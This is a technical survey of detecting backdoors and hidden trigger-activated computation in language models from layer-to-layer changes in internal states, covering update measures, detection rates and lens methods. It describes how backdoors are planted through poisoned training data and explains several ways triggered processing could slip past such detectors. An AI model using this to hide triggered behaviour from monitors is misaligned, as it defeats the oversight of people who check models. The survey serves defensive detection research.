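# What layer-to-layer changes reveal about hidden conditional computation in language models

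## How layers build on a shared vector, and what hidden conditional computation means

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Almost all current ones are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer produces an intermediate state, which anyone with access to the model's internals can record. Hidden conditional computation is processing in these layers that starts only when the input meets a condition so rare that ordinary use and testing do not trigger it. Someone may have planted it by adding altered examples to the training data, or it may have arisen by accident. Several research groups have looked for such processing by measuring how much the state changes from one layer to the next and treating an unusually abrupt change as a sign that hidden processing has started.

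A harmless example of hidden conditional computation is a model that continues English text in English, except after a fixed three-word phrase, when it switches to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes such a model, whose developers planted a Latin phrase as the trigger during training.

### From tokens to a prediction

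The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table, the embedding, turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (4,096 in the model with the Latin phrase). The model keeps one vector per token, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream.

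A layer has two sublayers. The first, attention, consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The second, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's vector separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, says that attention mainly routes information, while the MLPs mainly transform features and recall facts. In the English-to-French model, the next-token prediction comes from the vector at the last position, so if the phrase appears earlier in the text, only attention can carry its effect to that position.

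Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the steps for the common design in which a normalisation precedes each sublayer. With h(l) for the residual stream on entry to layer l:

a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m(l) = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. It acts only on the copy that enters the sublayer; the stream itself passes by unchanged and picks up the sublayer's output through plain addition. Rearranging the last line gives the layer update, the state after the layer minus the state before it:

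h(l+1) − h(l) = a(l) + m(l)

Csordás and colleagues call this quantity a layer's contribution, and Min, Pham and Sun (2026) call it representation velocity in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*.

After the last layer, the stream equals the original embedding plus the sum of all the layer updates. The model normalises this vector and multiplies it by an output matrix (unembedding) to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

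Because the final state is a sum, different sets of updates can produce the same result. Suppose the model outputs French once the stream has moved six units in a direction that favours French words. One layer can supply all six units, or twelve layers can supply half a unit each, if we ignore how later layers would respond to the difference. Small updates can also matter. Elhage and colleagues note that a single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of the stream, and that information persists there until another layer cancels it by adding its negative. A small signal can therefore pass through many layers before any layer uses it.

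The update equation no longer fits every model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, replaces the single stream with several parallel ones. If X is the stack of streams and F the layer, the rule becomes

X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l))

where A combines the streams into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the streams with each other on the way past. Subtracting one state from the next now gives the layer's output plus the effect of the mixing, and a large difference could come from either. How much this matters depends on depth. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined the 43-layer DeepSeek-V4-Flash and switched the mixing off in one half at a time. In layers 22 to 42 this raised perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by only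 1.9%; in layers 0 to 21 it raised perplexity by 41%. The difference between adjacent states thus keeps roughly its old meaning in the later half of that model and loses it in the earlier half. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) makes the general point that most methods for interpreting models assume a single stream and do not carry over directly.

### Refinement and circuits

Researchers have two broad accounts of what the layers do with the stream. The first, called the refinement hypothesis or iterative inference, holds that successive layers improve one shared estimate of the output. In the version given by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, each layer gradually shapes the distribution over the next token, moving the state in a direction that lowers the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

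*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) describes the circuit hypothesis as the idea that small subnetworks carry out most of a model's capabilities. A circuit is a small set of components, such as particular heads and MLPs, and the paths that carry information between them. The standard example is the induction head, which works with a head in an earlier layer to find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, which makes sense because one head must finish before the other can start.

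Real circuits don't always fit the definition neatly. Shi and colleagues tested whether six published circuits preserve the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is localised in them, and whether they contain any unnecessary parts. The circuits that researchers had hard-coded into a model met all three criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

In *Is One Layer Enough?*, a study of transformers for tabular data, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) call the two hypotheses "non-competing". Refinement describes how each update affects the prediction, while the circuit hypothesis describes which components produced the update, and from what inputs. In the English-to-French model, a few heads that respond to the phrase and an MLP that raises the scores of French words would make up a circuit, and their outputs could still shift the prediction towards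 French a little at a time. The two hypotheses can also describe different parts of a model's computation. Csordás and colleagues report both patterns in Llama 3.1 70B, where the later half of the layers mostly adjusts the output distribution and some pairs of layers, sometimes far apart, build directly on each other.

Neither hypothesis specifies how large an update should be. A single large update that corrects a wrong guess is also a refinement, even though the word suggests small ones.

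### Three senses of conditional computation

In engineering, conditional computation is a deliberate way to save work. *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015) defines it as activating only some of a network's units, depending on the input. *Conditional computation in neural networks* (Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that select which tokens a layer processes, which parts of a layer run, or which layers run at all. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for any one token. These selections are part of the design, and whoever runs the model can log them. A hidden trigger has no such selection step to log. Its condition is learned in training and stored in the weights, and it shows only in the values that the layers compute. For hidden triggers, "conditional computation" can mean three things,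 which should be kept separate.

The weakest sense of conditional computation is input dependence. Any network whose output is not constant computes different states for different inputs. An English sentence and a French one produce different attention patterns and layer updates, but these differences don't show that the network has separate machinery for each language.

A stronger claim is that some inputs use a distinct circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this by holding a task fixed and varying its surface, for example the number of people in a sentence or whether the syntax was active or passive. In 86 of 136 pairs of variants, the circuit for one variant transferred to the other, but not the reverse. Some pairs showed no transfer either way, and the paper takes these as its best evidence for different mechanisms. The two circuits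 in such a pair still typically shared 45% of their strongest connections, compared with 54% for pairs with transfer both ways, so how distinct they are is a matter of degree. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that the extraction settings and the choice of prompts can also change which circuit a researcher finds.

Instructions stated openly in a prompt also produce conditional processing. *Test, then Route* (2026) examined such if-then rules and divided the model's work into testing the condition and routing to the matching answer. The test took place in the middle layers in all six languages studied. A prompt that asks for French whenever the weather comes up would require this kind of processing, but it would not be hidden, because the prompt states the rule.

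The remaining sense is the dormant circuit, which stays unused until a rare trigger appears. A trigger is an input feature, such as the fixed phrase before the French, that switches on an otherwise inactive behaviour. Only a dormant circuit can escape ordinary testing, because its trigger may never appear in the test. If a fraction p of prompts contains the trigger, the probability that n independent prompts all lack it is (1 − p)^n. In a test of a million prompts, a circuit that one prompt in a hundred engages will run about 10,000 times, so testers can observe its effects. A phrase that occurs in one prompt in a billion has about one chance in a thousand of appearing at all. Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

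### Backdoors and detection rates

A concealed behaviour, whatever its origin, is one that ordinary testing misses because its condition is rarely met. "Backdoor" is a narrower term for a trigger and behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model. Under the formal definition in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), a model meant to compute f has a backdoor if its output stays close to f(x) for every prompt x on which some condition E is false, and departs from it when E is true. The definition allows the trigger to be encoded in the prompt, so it need not be a phrase that a reader would notice.

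Planting a backdoor takes little data. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024), a paper on removing backdoors, altered 500 of the 52,000 examples in a training set. For the language switch, that would mean 500 prompts that contain the phrase and have French answers, with the rest left normal. Training with the usual objective then teaches the model both the normal behavior and the exception.

A backdoor can be much harder to detect than one triggered by a rare phrase. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can use a digital signature scheme to give any model a backdoor that nobody can detect by querying it. This is a reason to look inside the model. The paper also describes backdoors that remain undetectable even with full access to the weights and training data, but it constructs them for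 particular learning algorithms much simpler than transformer training.

Work on detection defines attack success rate in two ways. For a backdoored model, or for a defence that alters the model, it is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour. For a detector, it is the share of triggered inputs that pass unflagged. If 100 prompts contain the phrase and the detector flags 97, the attack success rate is 3%, whether or not the three missed prompts would have made the model produce French. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. Its practical effect depends on the volume of traffic. A rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts, and the same traffic may contain only one triggered prompt or none.

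Both rates depend on the threshold at which the detector raises an alarm, and lowering one rate usually raises the other. The AUC, or area under the curve, doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random triggered input above a random clean one, so it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

### From a jump to a hidden branch

*CROW*, by Min and colleagues, states explicitly that layer updates can expose a trigger, because clean inputs produce smooth transitions between layers while triggers cause abrupt inconsistencies. A later detector by Min, Pham and Sun extends the idea to prompts that persuade a model to ignore its safety training and to instructions hidden in documents. *TMT* (2026) applies a version of this idea to models that control robots. It learns to predict each layer's normal change and scores how far the actual change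 departs from the prediction.

The inference is that normal layers change the state smoothly, so an abrupt change marks a hidden branch. It has two premises.

One assumption is that normal processing is smooth. The *CROW* paper states this as a bound on clean models, in which the distance between h(l+1) and h(l) never exceeds some small value τ. If harmless text also produces sharp changes, those changes no longer distinguish triggers, and the false-positive rate rises.

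The other premise is that hidden branches are abrupt. Min and colleagues propose that this is because the model overfits to the few poisoned examples, and the small disturbance that a trigger makes in the embedding can then grow as each layer multiplies it. This growth may be exponential, but it is spread over many layers, and the argument does not imply a jump at any particular one. If a hidden branch can instead build up in steps of ordinary size, like the twelve half-unit steps towards French, triggered prompts will go unflagged no matter how smooth normal processing is.

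## How to measure the change between two layers

Whether a layer changes the state smoothly or abruptly depends on how we measure the change. Every measure below reduces the layer update, written u(l), to one number, so each discards some information about the update.

### Length and direction

The simplest measure is the length of the update:

‖u(l)‖ = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²)

Summing this over all layers gives the length of the path that the state takes through the model. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) uses this length to compare prompts. Length ignores both the direction of each update and the size of the state that receives it. That size changes a lot with depth. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports average growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, or roughly eightfold over 48 layers.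 Its favoured explanation is that normalisation makes it hard for a layer to cancel what is already in the stream, but easy to overshadow it by writing something slightly larger. An update of a given length is therefore a smaller change, relative to the state, near the end of the model.

Dividing by the length of the state corrects for this:

relative length = ‖u(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

However, the ratio itself tends to change with depth. Csordás and colleagues point out that in an untrained model every sublayer's output has the same expected length, so later layers contribute relatively less as the stream grows. Training could compensate with larger weights in later layers, but most training penalizes large weights, so a ratio that is ordinary at layer 5 may be unusual at layer 60.

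A third measure is the cosine similarity of adjacent states:

cos(h(l), h(l+1)) = h(l)·h(l+1) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+1)‖)

The dot product in the numerator multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The cosine is 1 when the states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles; some papers give the angle instead. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) uses angles because straight-line distance mixes a change of direction with the growth of the stream. However, cosine does not measure stretching, so an update that doubles the state leaves the cosine at exactly 1.

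Adjacent states also look alike because h(l+1) contains h(l). Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues found an almost perfect linear relationship between the states of successive layers, with a similarity score of 0.99 (*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, 2024). The relationship weakened when they removed h(l), because the layers' own outputs have small norms.

A layer can matter a great deal even if it turns the state only slightly. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) proves that removing the layer that turns the state least can drop a transformer's accuracy on a dataset from perfect to zero, however small that turn is. The construction requires later layers to amplify the small change, and other layers to make large changes in coordinates that don't affect the output. In practice, layer 16 of OLMo looks minor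 by cosine similarity, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. Across three models, a layer's ranking by cosine similarity differed from its ranking by lost accuracy in 93.8% of cases, and differed substantially in 53.6%. The experiments cover ordinary tasks rather than triggers, but they show that a small angle doesn't prove that little happened.

The cosine between the update and the state it joins describes what the layer does to existing content:

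cos(u(l), h(l)) = u(l)·h(l) / (‖u(l)‖ ‖h(l)‖)

Csordás and colleagues read a positive cosine as strengthening features already in the stream, a negative cosine as erasing them, and a cosine near zero as writing something new. They caution that this reading may not fully apply to models, which probably store many features in overlapping directions. They also note that if a layer writes a new feature while it strengthens or erases an old one, the new feature does not show up in the cosine.

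These last three measures are tied together. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) writes out the identity ‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·u + ‖u‖². If r is the relative length and c the cosine between update and state, it follows that

cos(h(l), h(l+1)) = (1 + rc) / √(1 + 2rc + r²)

so a jump in adjacent cosine is not independent confirmation of a jump in the other two.

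### Turns and predictions

The turning angle compares one update with the next:

θ(l) = arccos[ u(l−1)·u(l) / (‖u(l−1)‖ ‖u(l)‖) ]

The turning angle ignores the length of the updates, so two tiny steps at right angles count as much as two huge ones. The angle would be small if the state followed a smooth curve. But in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that on ordinary web text, successive updates correlate only weakly and the turning angle is typically large.

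Pandey and colleagues report much smaller angles, about 41 to 48 degrees for reasoning prompts and 15 to 18 degrees for prompts that vary only in wording. They mostly averaged the state over all tokens first, whereas Liu and colleagues followed single tokens, which may explain part of the difference. One figure caption in the Pandey paper also refers to "mock data", so Liu and colleagues' results are the safer baseline.

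*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) averages how much the path turns over all layers, and also divides the path's length by the straight-line distance between its ends. A ratio of 1 means the path is straight. Either summary can hide a single jump among dozens of layers. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "curvature" for a different quantity, the turning from one token to the next at a fixed layer.

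Another approach measures the change in what the model would predict. A lens turns an intermediate state into a prediction over the vocabulary, either with the model's own output matrix or with a small trained map. If p is the lens prediction before a layer and q the one after it, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) ln[ p(t) / q(t) ]

summed over all tokens t. The order matters. Suppose a layer lowers the probability of an English word from 99% to 90% and raises that of a French word from 1% to 10%. The divergence is 0.07 in one order and 0.14 in the other. Csordás and colleagues compare each layer's lens prediction with the model's final one, which measures how far the prediction still has to go rather than the size of the latest step.

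Lens divergence misses changes that do not yet affect the scores, such as a signal that one layer writes for a much later layer to use. Geometry and prediction are more closely linked in later layers. *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that, in the later layers, states separated by small angles gave similar next-token predictions, while differences in length were largely unrelated to the prediction.

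### Distance from a normal update

None of these measures accounts for how much a given layer usually changes the state, which varies widely. Liu and colleagues found that in the 24-layer Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turn the state by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers turn it by about 26 degrees (0.45 radians). In deeper models of the same family, the middle layers turn it less, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. A turn of 26 degrees could therefore be normal in one model and unusually large in another.

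Min and colleagues build the baseline into the measure. They run 200 harmless prompts, the calibration set, and record the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of every coordinate of the update at every layer. A new update then gets the score

s(l) = √( Σ [ (uᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ ]² )

which statisticians call a diagonal Mahalanobis distance. A coordinate that barely moves on clean text has a small σ, so even a slight shift in it raises the score.

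An example with three coordinates shows how far the measures can disagree. Let the state be (100, 1, 0), and let clean updates have zero mean and spreads of 5, 0.2 and 0.2. Compare two possible updates:

| Measure | Update (0, 2, 0) | Update (8, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 | 8 |
| Relative length | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Cosine of adjacent states | 0.9998 | 0.9999997 |
| Cosine of update and state | 0.01 | 0.99995 |
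| Standardised distance | 10 | 1.6 |

The second update is four times as long, but it lies in a coordinate that often moves by that much. The first is 10 standard deviations out, yet it barely changes the cosine of adjacent states. The cosine of update and state is also misleading, because its value of 0.01 suggests that the layer wrote something new when it tripled the second coordinate from 1 to 3. If the two updates came from successive layers, the turning angle would be 90 degrees. The lens divergence could take any value, since it depends on the output matrix. Calling a change "abrupt" therefore requires specifying the measure and the baseline.

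Coordinates that vary little may still matter. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) kept only the eight directions that account for 95% of the variance in GPT-2's states, and perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. Min and colleagues also compared 16 candidate signals on Llama-3-8B, including KL divergence, cosine similarity and lengths. The layer update separated triggered from clean inputs best, by 2.2 standard deviations on average.

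One weakness of standardising is that a large change in a single coordinate can be lost in the total. With 4,096 coordinates, a typical clean update scores about 64, the square root of 4,096, and a single coordinate 10 standard deviations out raises that only to about 64.8. If the coordinates were independent and normally distributed, that increase would be roughly one standard deviation of the clean scores, which is well within the normal range. The measure works best when a trigger disturbs many quiet coordinates at once. Min and colleagues' detector standardises the scores again within each layer before combining them, but this cannot recover a signal already lost in the sum.

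The score also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating them leaves every length and angle unchanged but changes each coordinate's spread, and therefore the standardised distance. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread tested whether a model's own axes are special by measuring kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are common. The distribution was far from normal in the model's own coordinates, but its kurtosis was almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. So the axes are not arbitrary, although this doesn't show that triggers line up with them.

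Finally, the baseline holds only for the kind of text that produced it. Min and colleagues found that calibration on general instructions did not transfer to email or to questions about code.

### Large coordinates and the choice of token

In the example, the coordinate with the value 100 almost entirely determines the cosine. Real models also have coordinates that dominate it. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) took random pairs of tokens in four older models and split their cosine similarity into the contribution of each coordinate. In the next-to-last layer of XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 supplied more than 99% of the average similarity. In the same layer of BERT, after one coordinate was removed, similarities computed from the remaining 767 explained only about 5% of the variation in the original similarities. But when Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates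 to zero one at a time, the ones that dominated the cosine were not the ones that affected the predictions most. Subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation largely stopped a few coordinates from dominating the cosine.

In newer models, the largest values are more extreme and occur on particular tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that they are several orders of magnitude larger than typical values and appear only in intermediate layers. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they occupy fixed coordinates, mostly on the first token or on delimiters such as punctuation. They are closely tied to attention heads that attend mostly to an uninformative token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that the first token's state grows by a factor of 1,000 to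 10,000 at a layer that depends on the model but not on the input. In Pythia-410m, this is layer 5.

This makes the choice of token important. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the first one's state is 1,000 times as long as each of the others. The first token then contributes more than 90% of the length of the average state, even if the other 99 all point the same way. A jump in the average may be only the usual growth of the first token, and a change at any other position can disappear. Averaging the cosine scores of separate tokens, as Hinostroza and colleagues do, gives each token equal weight but still dilutes a change at one position.

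Pandey and colleagues average across tokens to get one state per prompt that depends less on position and prompt length. Min and colleagues use only the last token. This avoids the first token's huge values, but it misses a trigger earlier in the prompt until attention has carried the trigger's effect to the last token. Liu and colleagues found that the states of 0.4% of tokens, mostly the first in a document, barely change direction in the middle layers. These tokens need their own baseline when every token is measured separately.

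### Three different comparisons

So far the comparison has been between one layer and the next, for the same input and the same model. Researchers also make it for whole datasets, with centred kernel alignment (CKA). If A and B hold the states of many inputs at two layers, one row per input, with the column means subtracted, *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) gives the linear version as

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

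where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) notes that CKA does not change if a layer rotates all states together or rescales them equally, and that two layers can have high CKA while encoding different features. It also gives no score to an individual prompt. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) found that the cosine for single samples, averaged over many, follows CKA closely, and that both states look more alike the closer the two layers are. Min and colleagues cite this regularity as a main motivation for their detector. It is a pattern in averages, though, and individual harmless prompts can depart from it.

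A second comparison holds the layer fixed and subtracts h(l) for a clean prompt from h(l) for a triggered one. The result can differ completely from the layer update. If twelve layers each move the triggered state half a unit towards French, no single update stands out, but the triggered state ends up six units away from the clean one. The last layer, on the other hand, may turn both states by nearly a right angle and add little to the gap between them. A researcher who planted the trigger can pair each prompt with a copy that lacks it, ideally with a harmless phrase of the same length in its place. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can only compare a new prompt with a collection of clean ones. Min and colleagues' score combines the two comparisons by measuring how unusual a prompt's update from one layer to the next is among clean prompts.

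The third comparison is between a suspect model and a trusted reference model given the same input. If the suspect is a fine-tuned copy of the reference, one can subtract their states directly, although harmless fine-tuning changes the states too. For models trained separately, subtraction is meaningless, because coordinate 17 in one has no particular relation to coordinate 17 in the other. Csordás and colleagues had to train linear maps from the layers of one Qwen model to those of another before comparing them. CleanGen, one of the defences that Min and colleagues test against, avoids the problem by comparing the two models' token probabilities, but it requires running both models at once.

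## Evidence from lenses and gradients that layers refine a prediction

The refinement hypothesis holds that layer updates improve the model's prediction. The length and direction of an update alone do not show whether it does, so researchers have compared updates with the gradient of the loss and read a prediction out of every layer.

### The gradient argument

The gradient argument comes from work on image classifiers. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, studied residual networks (ResNets), whose blocks add their outputs to a running state much as transformer layers do. Let Loss(h) be the loss that results when the final classifier reads the state h directly, without the remaining blocks. For a small update u(l), a first-order Taylor expansion gives

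Loss(h(l) + u(l)) ≈ Loss(h(l)) + u(l)·g(l)

Here g(l) is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises with each coordinate of h(l). The omitted terms grow with the square of the update. Since h(l) + u(l) is the state that enters the next block, the same step works again there, and repeating it up to the last block gives

Loss(final state) ≈ Loss(h(l)) + Σ u(j)·g(j)

where the sum runs over all blocks from l onwards. Training lowers the loss of the final state, and one way to do that is to make the inner products negative, so that updates point against the gradient. Each block then resembles a step of gradient descent, except that it changes the state rather than the weights.

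Suppose the loss is 2.00, the gradient is (0.5, 0) and the update is (−0.02, 0.3). The inner product is −0.01, so the loss falls to about 1.99. Almost all of the update's length lies in the second coordinate, which has no first-order effect on the loss.

The argument requires only that the sum over blocks be low, so one block could account for the whole decrease in loss and another could raise the loss. The argument also depends on updates being small, but in two of the four ResNets that Jastrzębski and colleagues trained, early updates were up to twice as long as the state they were added to. The omitted terms could easily outweigh the inner product in those cases.

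They measured the cosine between update and gradient on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images. The average cosine was negative for every block and, in the deeper networks, most negative in the later blocks. From this and the sizes of the updates, they concluded that early blocks tend to learn new representations while later ones refine them. The division also depends on the architecture. The two networks with large early updates had only one ordinary convolution layer outside the blocks. The other two had extra convolution layers between groups of blocks, and these layers learned much of the new representation.

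The later blocks made small corrections. When the researchers attached a classifier after each block in the last part of the network, accuracy rose very gradually from one block to the next. The improvements were mostly on borderline images, for which a change of less than 10% in probability was enough to make the classification right or wrong.

### The same test on a language model

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gradient test on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers, using about 16 million tokens of varied text. At every layer, the cosine between update and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but this downhill tendency is still larger than chance would produce. Among 250 random vectors with the same number of coordinates, only 5% of the pairwise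 cosines fell below −0.0006, while virtually all the cosines from the model did.

It also accounts for very little of each update. With a cosine of −0.05, the component along the gradient is 5% of the update's length, or 0.25% of its squared length. The other 99.75% has no first-order effect on the loss. Some of it may hold information that later layers will use, but the test cannot distinguish that from noise.

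Part of the remainder only stretches or shrinks the state. *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (2026) splits each update into a component parallel to the state, which rescales it, and a perpendicular component, which turns it. The parallel component was substantial at the sampled early, middle and late layers of two Qwen3 models. Because the final normalisation removes the state's length, rescaling has almost no effect on a prediction read directly from the state. It can still affect later processing, because lengthening the state makes the next update smaller relative to it.

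The 95% figure describes whole sequences, because Belrose and colleagues concatenated the states of 2,048 tokens into one vector of 8,388,608 coordinates before computing the cosine. Each token supplies less than 0.05% of them. If one token's update had an ordinary length but pointed in a direction that sharply increased the loss, the cosine for the sequence would barely change.

The choice of gradient also matters. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) points out that a gradient measured at an early layer is normally carried back from the end of the model through every later block, so it also reflects what those blocks do. A negative cosine with this gradient means that moving the state slightly in the update's direction would help the final output after further processing. The derivation requires an improvement in the prediction read directly from the state,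 which can only be checked by reading that prediction.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the last steps of the model early. It passes the state after some layer straight to the final normalisation, the output matrix W and the softmax:

LogitLens(h) = softmax(W·Norm(h))

Using the logit lens amounts to setting all the remaining layer updates to zero, as Belrose and colleagues note. On GPT-2, the lens's predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one from layer to layer, and this pattern did much to popularise the view that language models refine a prediction across layers.

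The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers use the same coordinates as the last one, and in several models they do not. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers, the lens's top prediction was often the input token. After "The cat sat", that prediction would be "sat". When a later layer replaces it with "on", the KL divergence between the two lens predictions may be very large, even though the model may never have favored "sat" as the next word. The state may only have moved into coordinates that the output matrix can decode, so the logit lens can show a jump where the model's estimate of the next word has not changed abruptly.

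The logit lens also systematically favours some tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction differed from the average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct these problems. It adds one affine map per layer, consisting of a matrix A and a vector b:

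TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A·h + b)

The vector b represents the average total of the updates that the lens leaves out, and A translates the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. The researchers keep the model fixed and train A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens prediction. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the correct next token, learning facts that the model lacks would not lower the lens's loss.

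On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its predictions tended to converge smoothly on the final output. A map trained for one layer usually worked at nearby layers with only a modest loss, which supports the idea that neighbouring layers share a representation. Some causal evidence also indicates that the lens relies on features the model uses. When Belrose and colleagues erased individual directions from the state at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model's output (rank correlation 0.89).

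A lens's training target can still make progress look smoother than it is. Suppose the state at layer 10 shows that the answer will be a colour, but the model computes which colour only at layer 30. A lens trained on final answers can already output the most likely colour at layer 10. If layer 30 then computes that same colour, the lens's top prediction does not change, and the computation at layer 30 is easy to miss.

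Balef and colleagues found a related effect in their models for tabular data. With the original decoder, performance rose suddenly at certain layers. Decoders trained separately for each layer performed well much earlier, so the early states held useful information in a form that the original decoder could not use. How gradual the process looks therefore depends partly on the decoder, but even the separately trained decoders showed an abrupt improvement in every model, followed in some by smaller gains.

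### Early guesses that later layers replace

More recent lens studies suggest that predictions don't always improve steadily across layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and described a process called "guess-then-refine". At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, such as "the", compared with about 33% at the last layer. Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80% of the early top predictions. If this describes the models correctly, they often refine a prediction by discarding the first candidate.

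*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, casts doubt on that reading. It compared lenses on the Claude models and found that in roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix A had almost no effect, and the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the vector b alone. Since b is the same for every prompt, it adds no information about the input. The best constant prediction is each token's overall frequency, so a lens of this kind would return common words whatever the state contained.

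To test for such a bias, Gupta and colleagues first showed that the tuned lens's average probability for each token matches the final layer's. But a lens that ignored its input and always returned those averages would also pass this test. They also retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. This makes the token's weight in training an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't test how much the prediction depends on the prompt.

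In these models the lens did not ignore its input completely, because its top token varied, and the Anthropic result comes from different models. Even so, the 60 to 80% replacement rate is weak evidence that the models themselves revise so many guesses, since the lens may have produced some of those guesses. The same problem affects the study's finding that determiners such as "the" first reach the top rank around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. A lens that returns "the" by default will be right in early layers whenever the next word is "the".

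Another experiment in the study uses activation patching instead of a lens. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another to test what that state causes. Gupta and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question with the options A to D and replaced the state at the answer position with one from a sentiment task, whose answers are "positive" and "negative". The model still answered with a letter when they replaced the state in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they replaced it in a later layer. So the state at the answer position starts to determine the set of possible answers partway through the model.

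The tuned lens predicted the depth of this switch well in three of the four models. It failed in Llama3-8B, where words outside the valid options, such as "neutral", also ranked near the top. The lens readings suggest that the model refines its prediction in two phases, first narrowing the vocabulary to the valid options and then choosing among them.

How late a prediction forms also depends on the text. For facts whose answers are three tokens long, the correct first token reached the top ranks in Pythia 6.9B at around layer 27 on average, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. After "New York", for example, the model can predict "City" in earlier layers. A late change in the lens prediction can therefore be normal for one token of an answer and unusual for the next.

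### Intermediate results that are not predictions

Both lenses treat the state as an estimate of the next token, but it can also hold intermediate results. To read these, Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they computed how a small change in the state would change the model's final state at the same position and at later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J, which takes the place of the remaining layers:

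JacobianLens(h) = softmax(W·Norm(J·h))

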